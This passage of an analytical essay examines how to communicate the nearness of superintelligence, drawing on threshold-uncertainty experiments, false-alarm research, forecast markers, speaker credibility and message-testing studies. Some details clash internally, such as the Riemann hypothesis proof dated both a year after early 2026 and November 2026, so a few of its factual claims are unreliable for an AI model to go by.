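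UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent date. That is plausible, and people who doubted the 2026 text were right to, since the year is nearly over and AI has not replaced workers on the scale it forecast. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. A significant result for only one date also doesn't show that the 2060 text raised worry more than the 2026 text did. With about 600 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

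The experiment concerned jobs rather than superintelligence, used one short text, and took place before the events of 2026. People who have since heard about the Hugging Face attack might react differently to an early date. Many people may also already be too worried about AI for an early date to change their views much. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention.

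Still, the result fits what researchers have found about other risks. People tend to think about distant events more vaguely, so climate campaigners have tried to make the future feel closer. In one experiment, people read an AI-generated letter written as if by someone living in the future, in some cases their own future child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations, and they made a good outcome seem less likely. So a speaker on AI probably loses little persuasive power by stating the date honestly.

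### Acting together when nobody knows where the danger starts

Uncertainty may do more damage when people have to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. The students announced targets and pledges beforehand but could break them.

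In one version, the students knew that the danger point was 150 chips, so they could keep their group safe by each spending €6 on 15 chips. Anyone who then held back a single €1 chip would lose €15. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten did so in another version, where the danger point was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and receives a €0.05 payment, but still ends up €0.80 worse off. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but nobody wants to be the one who buys it. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain danger point avoided the loss. When only the danger point was uncertain, students proposed higher targets than when they knew it (an average of 166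 chips, compared with 152), but bought about half as many chips (77, compared with 151).

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how much uncertainty the players could tolerate. If the danger point lies within a range of *R* chips, a further €1 chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its price only when *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges above and below that value.

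| Danger point | Value of a further €1 chip to its buyer | Groups (out of 10) that made certain of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 |

Warnings in real life usually arrive after people have been uncertain for some time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, imitated this in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. At first, the danger point could be anywhere from $0 to $240 in total contributions. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132, which improved cooperation, though not reliably. Learning that it was between $84 and $156 did not help. In earlier experiments that they review,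 people cooperated more when there was an uncertain danger point than when there was none.

AI companies are in a worse position than any of these players. Nobody knows what level of capability would be dangerous, or even how likely each level is to be the dangerous one, and groups in such games do particularly badly when they don't know these probabilities. So companies could agree that a dangerous threshold exists, yet each decide that its own restraint would make too little difference. Students with poker chips are only a rough model of companies with investors and rivals, but both have a similar incentive to leave restraint to others.

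A speaker can't solve this by inventing a precise danger point, because it would work only while people believed it. Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators wanted science to set the climate threshold because a political one would not be credible. They recommend changing the incentives instead. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join.

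### Quiet years after a correct warning

Suppose a researcher warns that AI has a 20% chance each year of crossing some threshold, and the estimate is exactly right. There is still a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that three years after this accurate warning, the audience will not have seen the threshold crossed.

Years that pass without the predicted event are still evidence. If a listener starts out thinking that this researcher and a sceptic who puts the chance at 2% a year are equally likely to be right, Bayes' rule shows how far the listener's confidence in the researcher should fall after those years.

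| Quiet years | Chance of this if the researcher is right | Chance of this if the sceptic is right | Listener's confidence in the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 51% | 94% | 35% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 27% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% | 12% |

If a researcher gives a probability that AI will cross the threshold within three years and it doesn't, listeners should trust the researcher somewhat less, but they have no reason to dismiss the warning. If it still hasn't happened after ten years, the researcher owes them an explanation. Someone who said AI would definitely cross the threshold within three years was wrong, but listeners who remember only the date will think both speakers made the same mistake.

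### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Tornado warnings are the best test of a "cry wolf" effect, because about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and compared their answers with official records. About 30% lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the warnings closely also notice more of the false ones.

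Other studies disagree. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in areas with more false alarms were less likely to have acted to protect themselves. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes since 1986 had killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. Casualties matter more than questionnaire answers, but they are only indirect evidence of how people responded. The size of the effect is uncertain, and anyone warning the public has no good grounds for assuming that it is zero.

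After repeated false alarms from the emergency siren in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. If a flood is coming, checking may use up the time she needs to escape. People have time to check a warning about AI, so checking is sensible.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Trainor and colleagues found that some residents counted a tornado as a false alarm if it changed direction or missed their property, and some did not know what the term meant. Warnings about AI could cause the same confusion. If AI took over research at one company but most people's jobs stayed the same, the forecaster could claim the warning was right while the public called it a false alarm.

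People who warn about superintelligence have a harder time earning trust than tornado forecasters do. Even when three out of four tornado warnings are false alarms, the fourth is right, and residents can see the damage. No forecast of superintelligence's arrival can have come true yet, so people who make one have to earn trust with smaller predictions that listeners can check.

### How many false alarms are worth having

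Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but then they miss more real events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US tornado forecasters have done this in recent years. Their skill has not changed, but they have demanded stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

The right balance depends on what people are supposed to do. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. A precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $50,000 is worth taking at any chance above 2%. It is therefore worth taking after every 5% warning, even though on average 19 of every 20 such warnings will not be followed by the event. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* applies the same reasoning to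 earthquake alerts, which are useful only to people who can tolerate some false ones.

*From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* recommends that public health planners take cheap steps, such as checking that laboratories are ready, on weaker evidence than expensive ones, such as reorganising health services. For AI, a 5% chance of a dangerous system within two years might justify asking companies to report their test results, while halting development might require a much higher probability. Listeners can more easily judge whether a probability is high enough if the speaker also names the action it is meant to justify.

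### Y2K, GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Y2K is the false alarm that older listeners are most likely to mention. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a computer used the wrong ages for pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

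People who call Y2K a false alarm tend to forget the repairs, though it is hard to tell how much the repairs mattered because some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. A successful warning about AI could be just as hard to judge, because if it persuaded companies to slow down, the predicted date would pass without the threshold being reached. The speaker should say "unless companies slow down" when first giving the date, because the condition sounds like an excuse if it is added afterwards.

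The reaction to GPT-5 was closer to a false all-clear. Before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the model had made him feel useless. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose which version of the model would answer made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Users complained, OpenAI restored an older model that they missed, and many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. Yet between o1 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 112 days, slightly faster than the trend since 2023. Commentators had compared GPT-5 with Altman's promises, when they should have compared it with earlier models.

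Two months later, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. This was a useful literature search but not new mathematics, and Weil deleted his post.

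Early in 2026, AI systems began producing new proofs for some Erdős problems. Anyone who had learned from the October episode to dismiss all such claims as hype would have been wrong within months. It was better to ask who had checked the claim. When Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, he published code that anyone with a large enough computer could test, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's reputation.

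### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no unmistakable sign of its approach would come. Some people would rather wait for such a sign than argue about probabilities.

In an experiment published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. The students in groups looked to one another to see whether there was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

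Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful, even though it adds little evidence of fire because most alarms are false or drills. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought AGI would have no such alarm. After any advance, some respected experts would still say AGI was decades away, and people would still worry about looking foolish.

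Yudkowsky added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. They hesitated for some time before anyone answered, though experts who are sure that AGI is far away ought to find that question easy.

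Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often respond to dangers without any alarm, as evidence accumulates and they talk about it. The world responded to ozone depletion in roughly this way. Her objection makes the lack of a fire alarm for AI less important, though it doesn't make such an alarm more likely.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a fairly good test of the argument in Yudkowsky's essay, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. The proof changed some forecasts, but Alexandr Wang and Yann LeCun still disagreed about whether superintelligence was arriving. So far, events have gone much as the essay predicted.

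A weakness of this test is that the people who named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign had not agreed with the sceptics on what a proof would mean. Nobody had written down how far a proof should raise the probability of superintelligence, or whether one produced with an expert's guidance would count. The test shows that a famous result doesn't settle the argument by itself, but not that a sign would fail if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

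### Markers agreed in advance

A marker is useful when the two sides give it different probabilities. Suppose people who think superintelligence is near give a 50% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will answer an open question in experimental biology without expert guidance, while people who think it is far off give 10%. An undecided listener starts at 50% for each view. If the event happens, the listener's probability for the first view should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If it doesn't, it should fall to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. If both sides had given the event a 90% chance, the listener should stay at 50% whether or not it happened, however impressive the result looked.

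Both sides have to state their probabilities before the result, because afterwards each can claim to have expected it. They also need to agree on a deadline, what would count, and who decides. Daniel Litt's bet on the Riemann hypothesis met most of these conditions, since he and his opponent knew what would settle it. OpenAI published its Critical level for cybersecurity almost three years before it judged that a model had reached it, so outsiders could compare the announcement with the earlier definition. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and an independent judge would have been more convincing.

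A marker that is easy to check may not measure what matters. The discussion of the essay *broad timelines* gives the example of AI doing every fully remote job. People might reserve 1% of those jobs for humans for legal or personal reasons, so AI would never meet the definition, even if it could do all the work that anyone cared about. Companies can also train their models for a well-known test. Several markers from different fields, with some test questions kept secret, are harder to meet by chance or by training for them.

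Agreeing on the response is just as important. For example, a government could promise a public inquiry if METR's 80% time horizon reaches a working week, and inspections if an AI company stops needing human researchers. An inquiry costs little, so a false alarm would do little harm. Inspections are more intrusive, but they would come only after much stronger evidence. Hurlstone and colleagues' results suggest that even a good warning may not produce cooperation without other support, which is a reason to agree on the response while the marker still seems far away.

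### Words and numbers for uncertainty

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. "Near", "soon" and "plausible" are no clearer, so each listener has to guess what number the speaker means.

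Speakers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments on facts such as unemployment figures. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The result may not fully apply to forecasts of superintelligence, which are far more uncertain than these facts about the present.

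Stating probabilities can also limit the harm from false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people use forecasts of freezing weather to decide whether to salt roads. Reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly suggests presenting volcanic alerts as signs of increased risk, because people lose faith fastest when they hear each alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

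### A bad statement of nearness and a better one

A badly worded warning might be: "Superintelligence is just around the corner, and it could be here as early as next year."

The claim that superintelligence "could" arrive "as early as" next year sounds bold but commits the speaker to almost nothing. "Could" is true even if the chance is 1%, and "as early as" allows any later date. Listeners will still hear a prediction for next year, and will remember it as a false alarm if superintelligence doesn't arrive that year. They also don't learn what the speaker means by superintelligence, or what would change the speaker's mind.

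A better version is: "I think there's about a one-in-three chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless companies deliberately slow down. Some forecasters expect it sooner and others much later. It probably won't happen by then, but one in three is high enough that I want governments to prepare now. At the end of 2027, I'll check whether AI agents can do most of the research tasks that take a person a day. If they can't, I'll lower my estimate to one in ten."

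The one-in-three figure is only an example, and another careful speaker might choose a different one, but each speaker's estimates must be consistent. If the speaker thinks the agents are as likely to pass that test as to fail it, the estimates the speaker would give after each result must average one in three. A speaker who would say 10% after a failure must therefore say about 57% after a success, and a listener can ask for that number too.

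## Choosing who speaks and testing the message

Most people can't check a claim about AI for themselves, so they judge the person making it, and may accept a careful estimate from one speaker but dismiss it from another. This is a problem because the people who know most about unreleased systems usually benefit from being believed.

### What Jacob Coxon could vouch for

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the decade ended, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". A day later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views.

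Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He had worked there for four months, and employees' shares vest only after six, so he left with none. He still had equity in OpenAI. His warning could lower the value of that equity as easily as raise it, but anyone who mentions the Anthropic shares he gave up should also mention his OpenAI equity.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, believes Coxon could testify to how people at the two companies think, but considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes a similar point about most insiders who predict extinction. Someone who trains language models may not know how hard it is to make and spread a deadly virus.

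Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct about what insiders believe and that Anthropic had no plan yet. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

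Hubinger also gave a number, which Coxon's post did not. CBS News reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10% and spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030, the period Coxon was describing. Coxon's "could" is compatible with either a 4% or a 40% chance. Neither man said when superintelligence would arrive, so a listener could come away from both statements very frightened but no better informed about how near it is.

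Two employees are also a poor sample of "the people building AI". Researchers who think the danger is small have little reason to resign in public, and reporters have little reason to quote those who stay. An anonymous survey of all researchers at the two companies would test Coxon's claim much better than more resignations.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. The headline on Mills's article calls him a whistleblower, which may lead readers to expect evidence of wrongdoing that he did not claim to have. Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon doubted that any company on its own could keep such a promise.

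Some critics attacked Coxon himself. Marcus describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* presents it as odd that a "junior researcher" had set off such a debate. Marcus considers it absurd to call someone "entry-level" after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Seniority matters only for some of Coxon's claims, since a junior employee can report what colleagues say over lunch but is unlikely to know what the board has decided.

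### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He adds that the fantasy distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. The essay in Prospect likewise criticises journalists for believing people in the industry, whether enthusiasts or doomers, and labelling critics "sceptics".

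Seymour's charge makes claims about both motives and effects. Coxon said almost the opposite about motives. He writes, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press and admit their fears in private. If warnings of doom were mainly a sales pitch, they ought to sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is our only source for this, though internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could confirm or refute it.

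A company has a commercial interest in convincing investors that its systems are extraordinarily powerful, and in convincing customers and regulators that they are under control. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence goes against that interest, so it is more informative than one more executive's prediction that superintelligence is coming.

A warning can help AI companies even if the speaker is sincere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down, even those independent of the industry, gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that AGI was imminent. He may be right, and that could be a reason not to give such a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

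How much a statement should change a listener's belief depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a listener gives a 30% chance that AI will take over AI research within two years. A company leader might announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 39%. An outside evaluator might say it 50% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, which should raise the estimate to 68%. The company leader's interest in making the claim weakens it as evidence, but it still counts in favour.

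In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

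This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. It is much weaker evidence about newsrooms and parliaments, where time is limited. An editor who runs Coxon's interview has to drop something else, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence may not get to facial recognition. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to count articles and hearings on other topics before and after a big warning.

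### Matching the speaker to the claim

Company leaders are the best source on what an unreleased model has done, provided outsiders can check some of it, but a much weaker source on what should happen next. In November, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the essay's main point. But he noted, in comments reported by Common Dreams, that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

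Leaders who keep building can still believe their own warnings, though listeners often conclude that they can't. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. That reasoning may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for them, but someone could hold it sincerely.

Academics can usually speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so he could talk about the dangers of AI. But most academics have not used the unreleased systems, and they have interests too, such as books to sell and reputations that depend on earlier predictions. They also disagree about whether superintelligence is close, so a producer can get either answer by choosing whom to call, such as Max Tegmark for yes or Melanie Mitchell for no.

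Elected officials can promise to act, but their technical evidence is second-hand. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Wang's essay by citing Hinton and calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn people before Congress regulated the industry. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation did not prompt it. Officials also belong to parties, which is a drawback now that American liberals and conservatives differ so much in how worried they are.

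An outside evaluator with access to company data is probably the best choice to make a claim about how fast AI is improving. METR had such access when it examined Anthropic's progress. It knew much of what an insider would know and had no product to sell, but it needed Anthropic's permission and had to accept redactions.

Whoever speaks should state their interests along with their credentials. Saying "I worked at Anthropic for four months and own shares in OpenAI" takes about five seconds. If listeners find out about the shares afterwards, they may discount everything else the speaker said.

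### What experiments show about the speaker

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss studied credibility by giving Yale students identical articles attributed to sources the students either trusted or distrusted. One article, on atomic submarines, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed a net total of about 23% of opinions and the distrusted ones about 7%, but the students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the difference in opinions had disappeared.

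Having a personal interest can even make speakers more persuasive, if they argue against it. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. Giving up his shares probably helped Coxon for the same reason.

There is less evidence about AI messages. In July 2026, Engagious tried a first script on its focus groups that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script, which participants found more plausible, cited the Hugging Face attack instead. Because the firm had replaced the names with an actual event, the improvement doesn't show that other names would have worked better.

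In the polls by AI Impacts, an appeal to expert opinion raised readers' estimates of the danger less than any other argument. Katja Grace and her colleagues found this interesting because people who worry about AI use that appeal constantly. One reader of their post suggested that the experts' figure was reassuring, because the text described experts as giving extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, and the median participant had started at 11%.

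Hovland and Weiss kept the words the same and changed only the speaker, but neither of these tests did. Until someone does this with a message about superintelligence, advice about who should deliver it is mostly guesswork.

### Messages that make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the largest test of what moves people to act, surveying 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose from each set the messages that would most and least motivate them to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

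Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children ranked second and were the most consistent. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality and mental health ranked lower, and those about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

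The main weakness of this method is that it only ranks concerns. Jobs would rank above extinction if they led 40% of people to sign a petition and extinction led 30%, but also if the figures were 4% and 3%. Nobody was given a real petition to sign. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

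A single unpopular message can also lower the average score of a theme that has only three messages. One mental health message described AI as a good therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real. Without its low score, the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise and use them to win rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. A speaker who wants to explain how close superintelligence is may hold the audience's attention better by talking about jobs, but the audience won't learn anything about superintelligence from that.

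To build up to catastrophic risk, Engagious began its August script with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. The script then presented the Hugging Face attack as an emerging problem, moved to future dangers, and ended with six proposed government measures, including federal safety tests and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. The firm calls the result a compelling narrative for men and women of both ideologies.

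The order is sensible because each step makes the next easier to imagine. But focus groups can't show that it works better than another order, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or any comparison with people who heard the steps in a different order. The firm also found in July that participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those measures may therefore not need to mention superintelligence, and an audience's support for regulation isn't evidence that it has understood a warning.

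### Messages that change beliefs and worries

Longer messages about catastrophe seem to change people's views, at least when researchers ask them immediately afterwards. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

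About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from 50% to 70%. The average rose by about six points.

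Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the event, people's estimates had not depended on how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew least gave higher estimates than those who knew most, and they had also gained the most confidence. If the experts are a good guide, the newcomers became more confident as they moved away from the right answer, but ten self-described experts are a weak benchmark.

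The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions an hour later in a room full of worried people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and even beforehand 93% agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Soares also gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported how well the event worked.

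Noah Wilson ran a smaller and cheaper experiment. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts, which took about three minutes on average, and then asked how it had affected them. The texts covered expert views, how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, Ajeya Cotra's story of the child employer, and a scenario in which people gradually lose control. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned.

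Wilson's study can't confirm, as he claims, that people's views are easy to influence, because he didn't measure participants' concern beforehand and gave nobody an unrelated text for comparison. Asking people whether a text has made them more concerned also invites them to say yes, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family. The loss-of-control scenario did best, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance. If the true differences were as large as those he observed, he would have needed about 215 people to have a good chance of detecting them.

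AI Impacts did use a comparison text, its dummy argument about music. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds. In the main round, the real arguments raised the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by about 1.3 points. People changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, possibly because it is hard to hit the same number twice. They gave much lower estimates with buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons were for 5% or less. Because the answer format had such a large effect, the 1.3-point change is hard to interpret.

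The changes in people's estimates also didn't match their opinions of the arguments. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Participants may have taken "compelling" to mean "well written".

Hou and colleagues included their "Doomsday" articles to check that a single reading session could change people's views. They chose articles about risk because a framing experiment by Palm and colleagues (2025) had suggested that such material can affect how people see AI. The 97 readers' opinions did change, but they answered different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. The questions could therefore explain part of the readers' loss of confidence in testing. Hou and colleagues could have ruled this out by comparing these readers with the hundreds who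 answered the same questions before and after neutral articles, but for this result they looked only at the change within this group.

### Why the results disagree

Taken alone, Trippenbach and colleagues' findings suggest that messages about extinction fail, while Wilson's suggest that they succeed with four people in five. Both can be right, because a parent might be somewhat more worried about extinction after three minutes of reading and still prefer to sign a petition about chatbots for children.

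| Test | Message | What people reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages | Which would most make them act | Other messages |
| Engagious | A script | Reactions, and views on regulation | An earlier script |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines | Concern about several harms | Other headlines |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | Probability of catastrophe | Their own earlier answers |
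| Wilson | A three-minute text | How much their concern had changed | Three other texts |
| AI Impacts | One argument | Probability of catastrophe | Their own earlier answers, and a text about music |
| Hou and colleagues | Three articles | Opinions of AI | Their own earlier answers |

Differences in what the messages were compared with explain much of the disagreement. Wilson, who used no comparison text, found the largest effects, and AI Impacts, which did use one, found the smallest. The messages also ranged from a single line to an hour of conversation, so their effects were likely to differ.

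None of these tests measured whether people understood how fast AI is improving or how near a particular threshold is. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but people are bad judges of their own understanding. Hou and colleagues asked nine comprehension questions and excluded the 85 of their 900 participants who answered fewer than seven correctly. This makes sense in a study of how wording affects people who have read the text, but in a test of an explanation, those 85 people's answers would be the most important result.

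Such a test might find that a little alarm helps comprehension. Among their participants, 38 of the 200 who read about language models in plain, non-human terms failed the questions, compared with three of the 100 who read about catastrophe. People may follow a frightening article more closely than a technical one, but the questions differed and may simply have been harder for the first group.

### A test of whether people understood

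A better test would randomly assign people to three texts of equal length. The first would explain how companies train chatbots, with nothing about the pace of progress, and would serve as the control. The second would be an ordinary warning that superintelligence may be near. The third would give the same warning with a named threshold, a short table of dated results and the range of forecasts. Everyone would then answer questions with right and wrong answers. For example, if the third text used METR's time horizons, some of the questions might be these:

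| Question | Correct answer | A revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best systems do about half the time? | Software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours | "Any task, for 16 hours" |
| If that length doubles every 131 days, what will it be in a year? | About 110 hours | "About 60 hours", which assumes steady growth |
| If AI reaches a working month on this measure, can it do most jobs? | No | "Yes" |
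| When do forecasters expect AI to outperform people at most work? | They disagree by decades | A single year |
| What would suggest that the threshold is further off? | For example, a longer doubling time | "Nothing" |

Some wrong answers should be too alarming and others too reassuring. Otherwise a text that made people agree with every frightening statement would get a high score. Numerical answers can earn partial credit based on how many doublings they are from the correct answer. By that measure, "about 60 hours" is a little less than one doubling too low.

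Nobody knows the correct date for superintelligence, so researchers shouldn't mark people's own beliefs about it as right or wrong. They can ask for a forecast of something that will be settled soon, such as whether METR will report an 80% time horizon above a stated length within three months. They can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who said 70% scores 0.09 and someone who said 20% scores 0.64. One event is weak evidence of anybody's judgement, so researchers need forecasts of at least ten or so.

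Participants should also say how concerned they are and what, if anything, they would do. Asking the same people all three kinds of question would show whether those who understand the pace of progress worry more, less or about different things.

The researchers should repeat the questions about four weeks later, by which time trusted sources had lost their advantage in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. The control group matters even more then, because everyone's answers may change if a company announces a spectacular result in the meantime. The researchers could then measure the text's effect only by comparing the groups.

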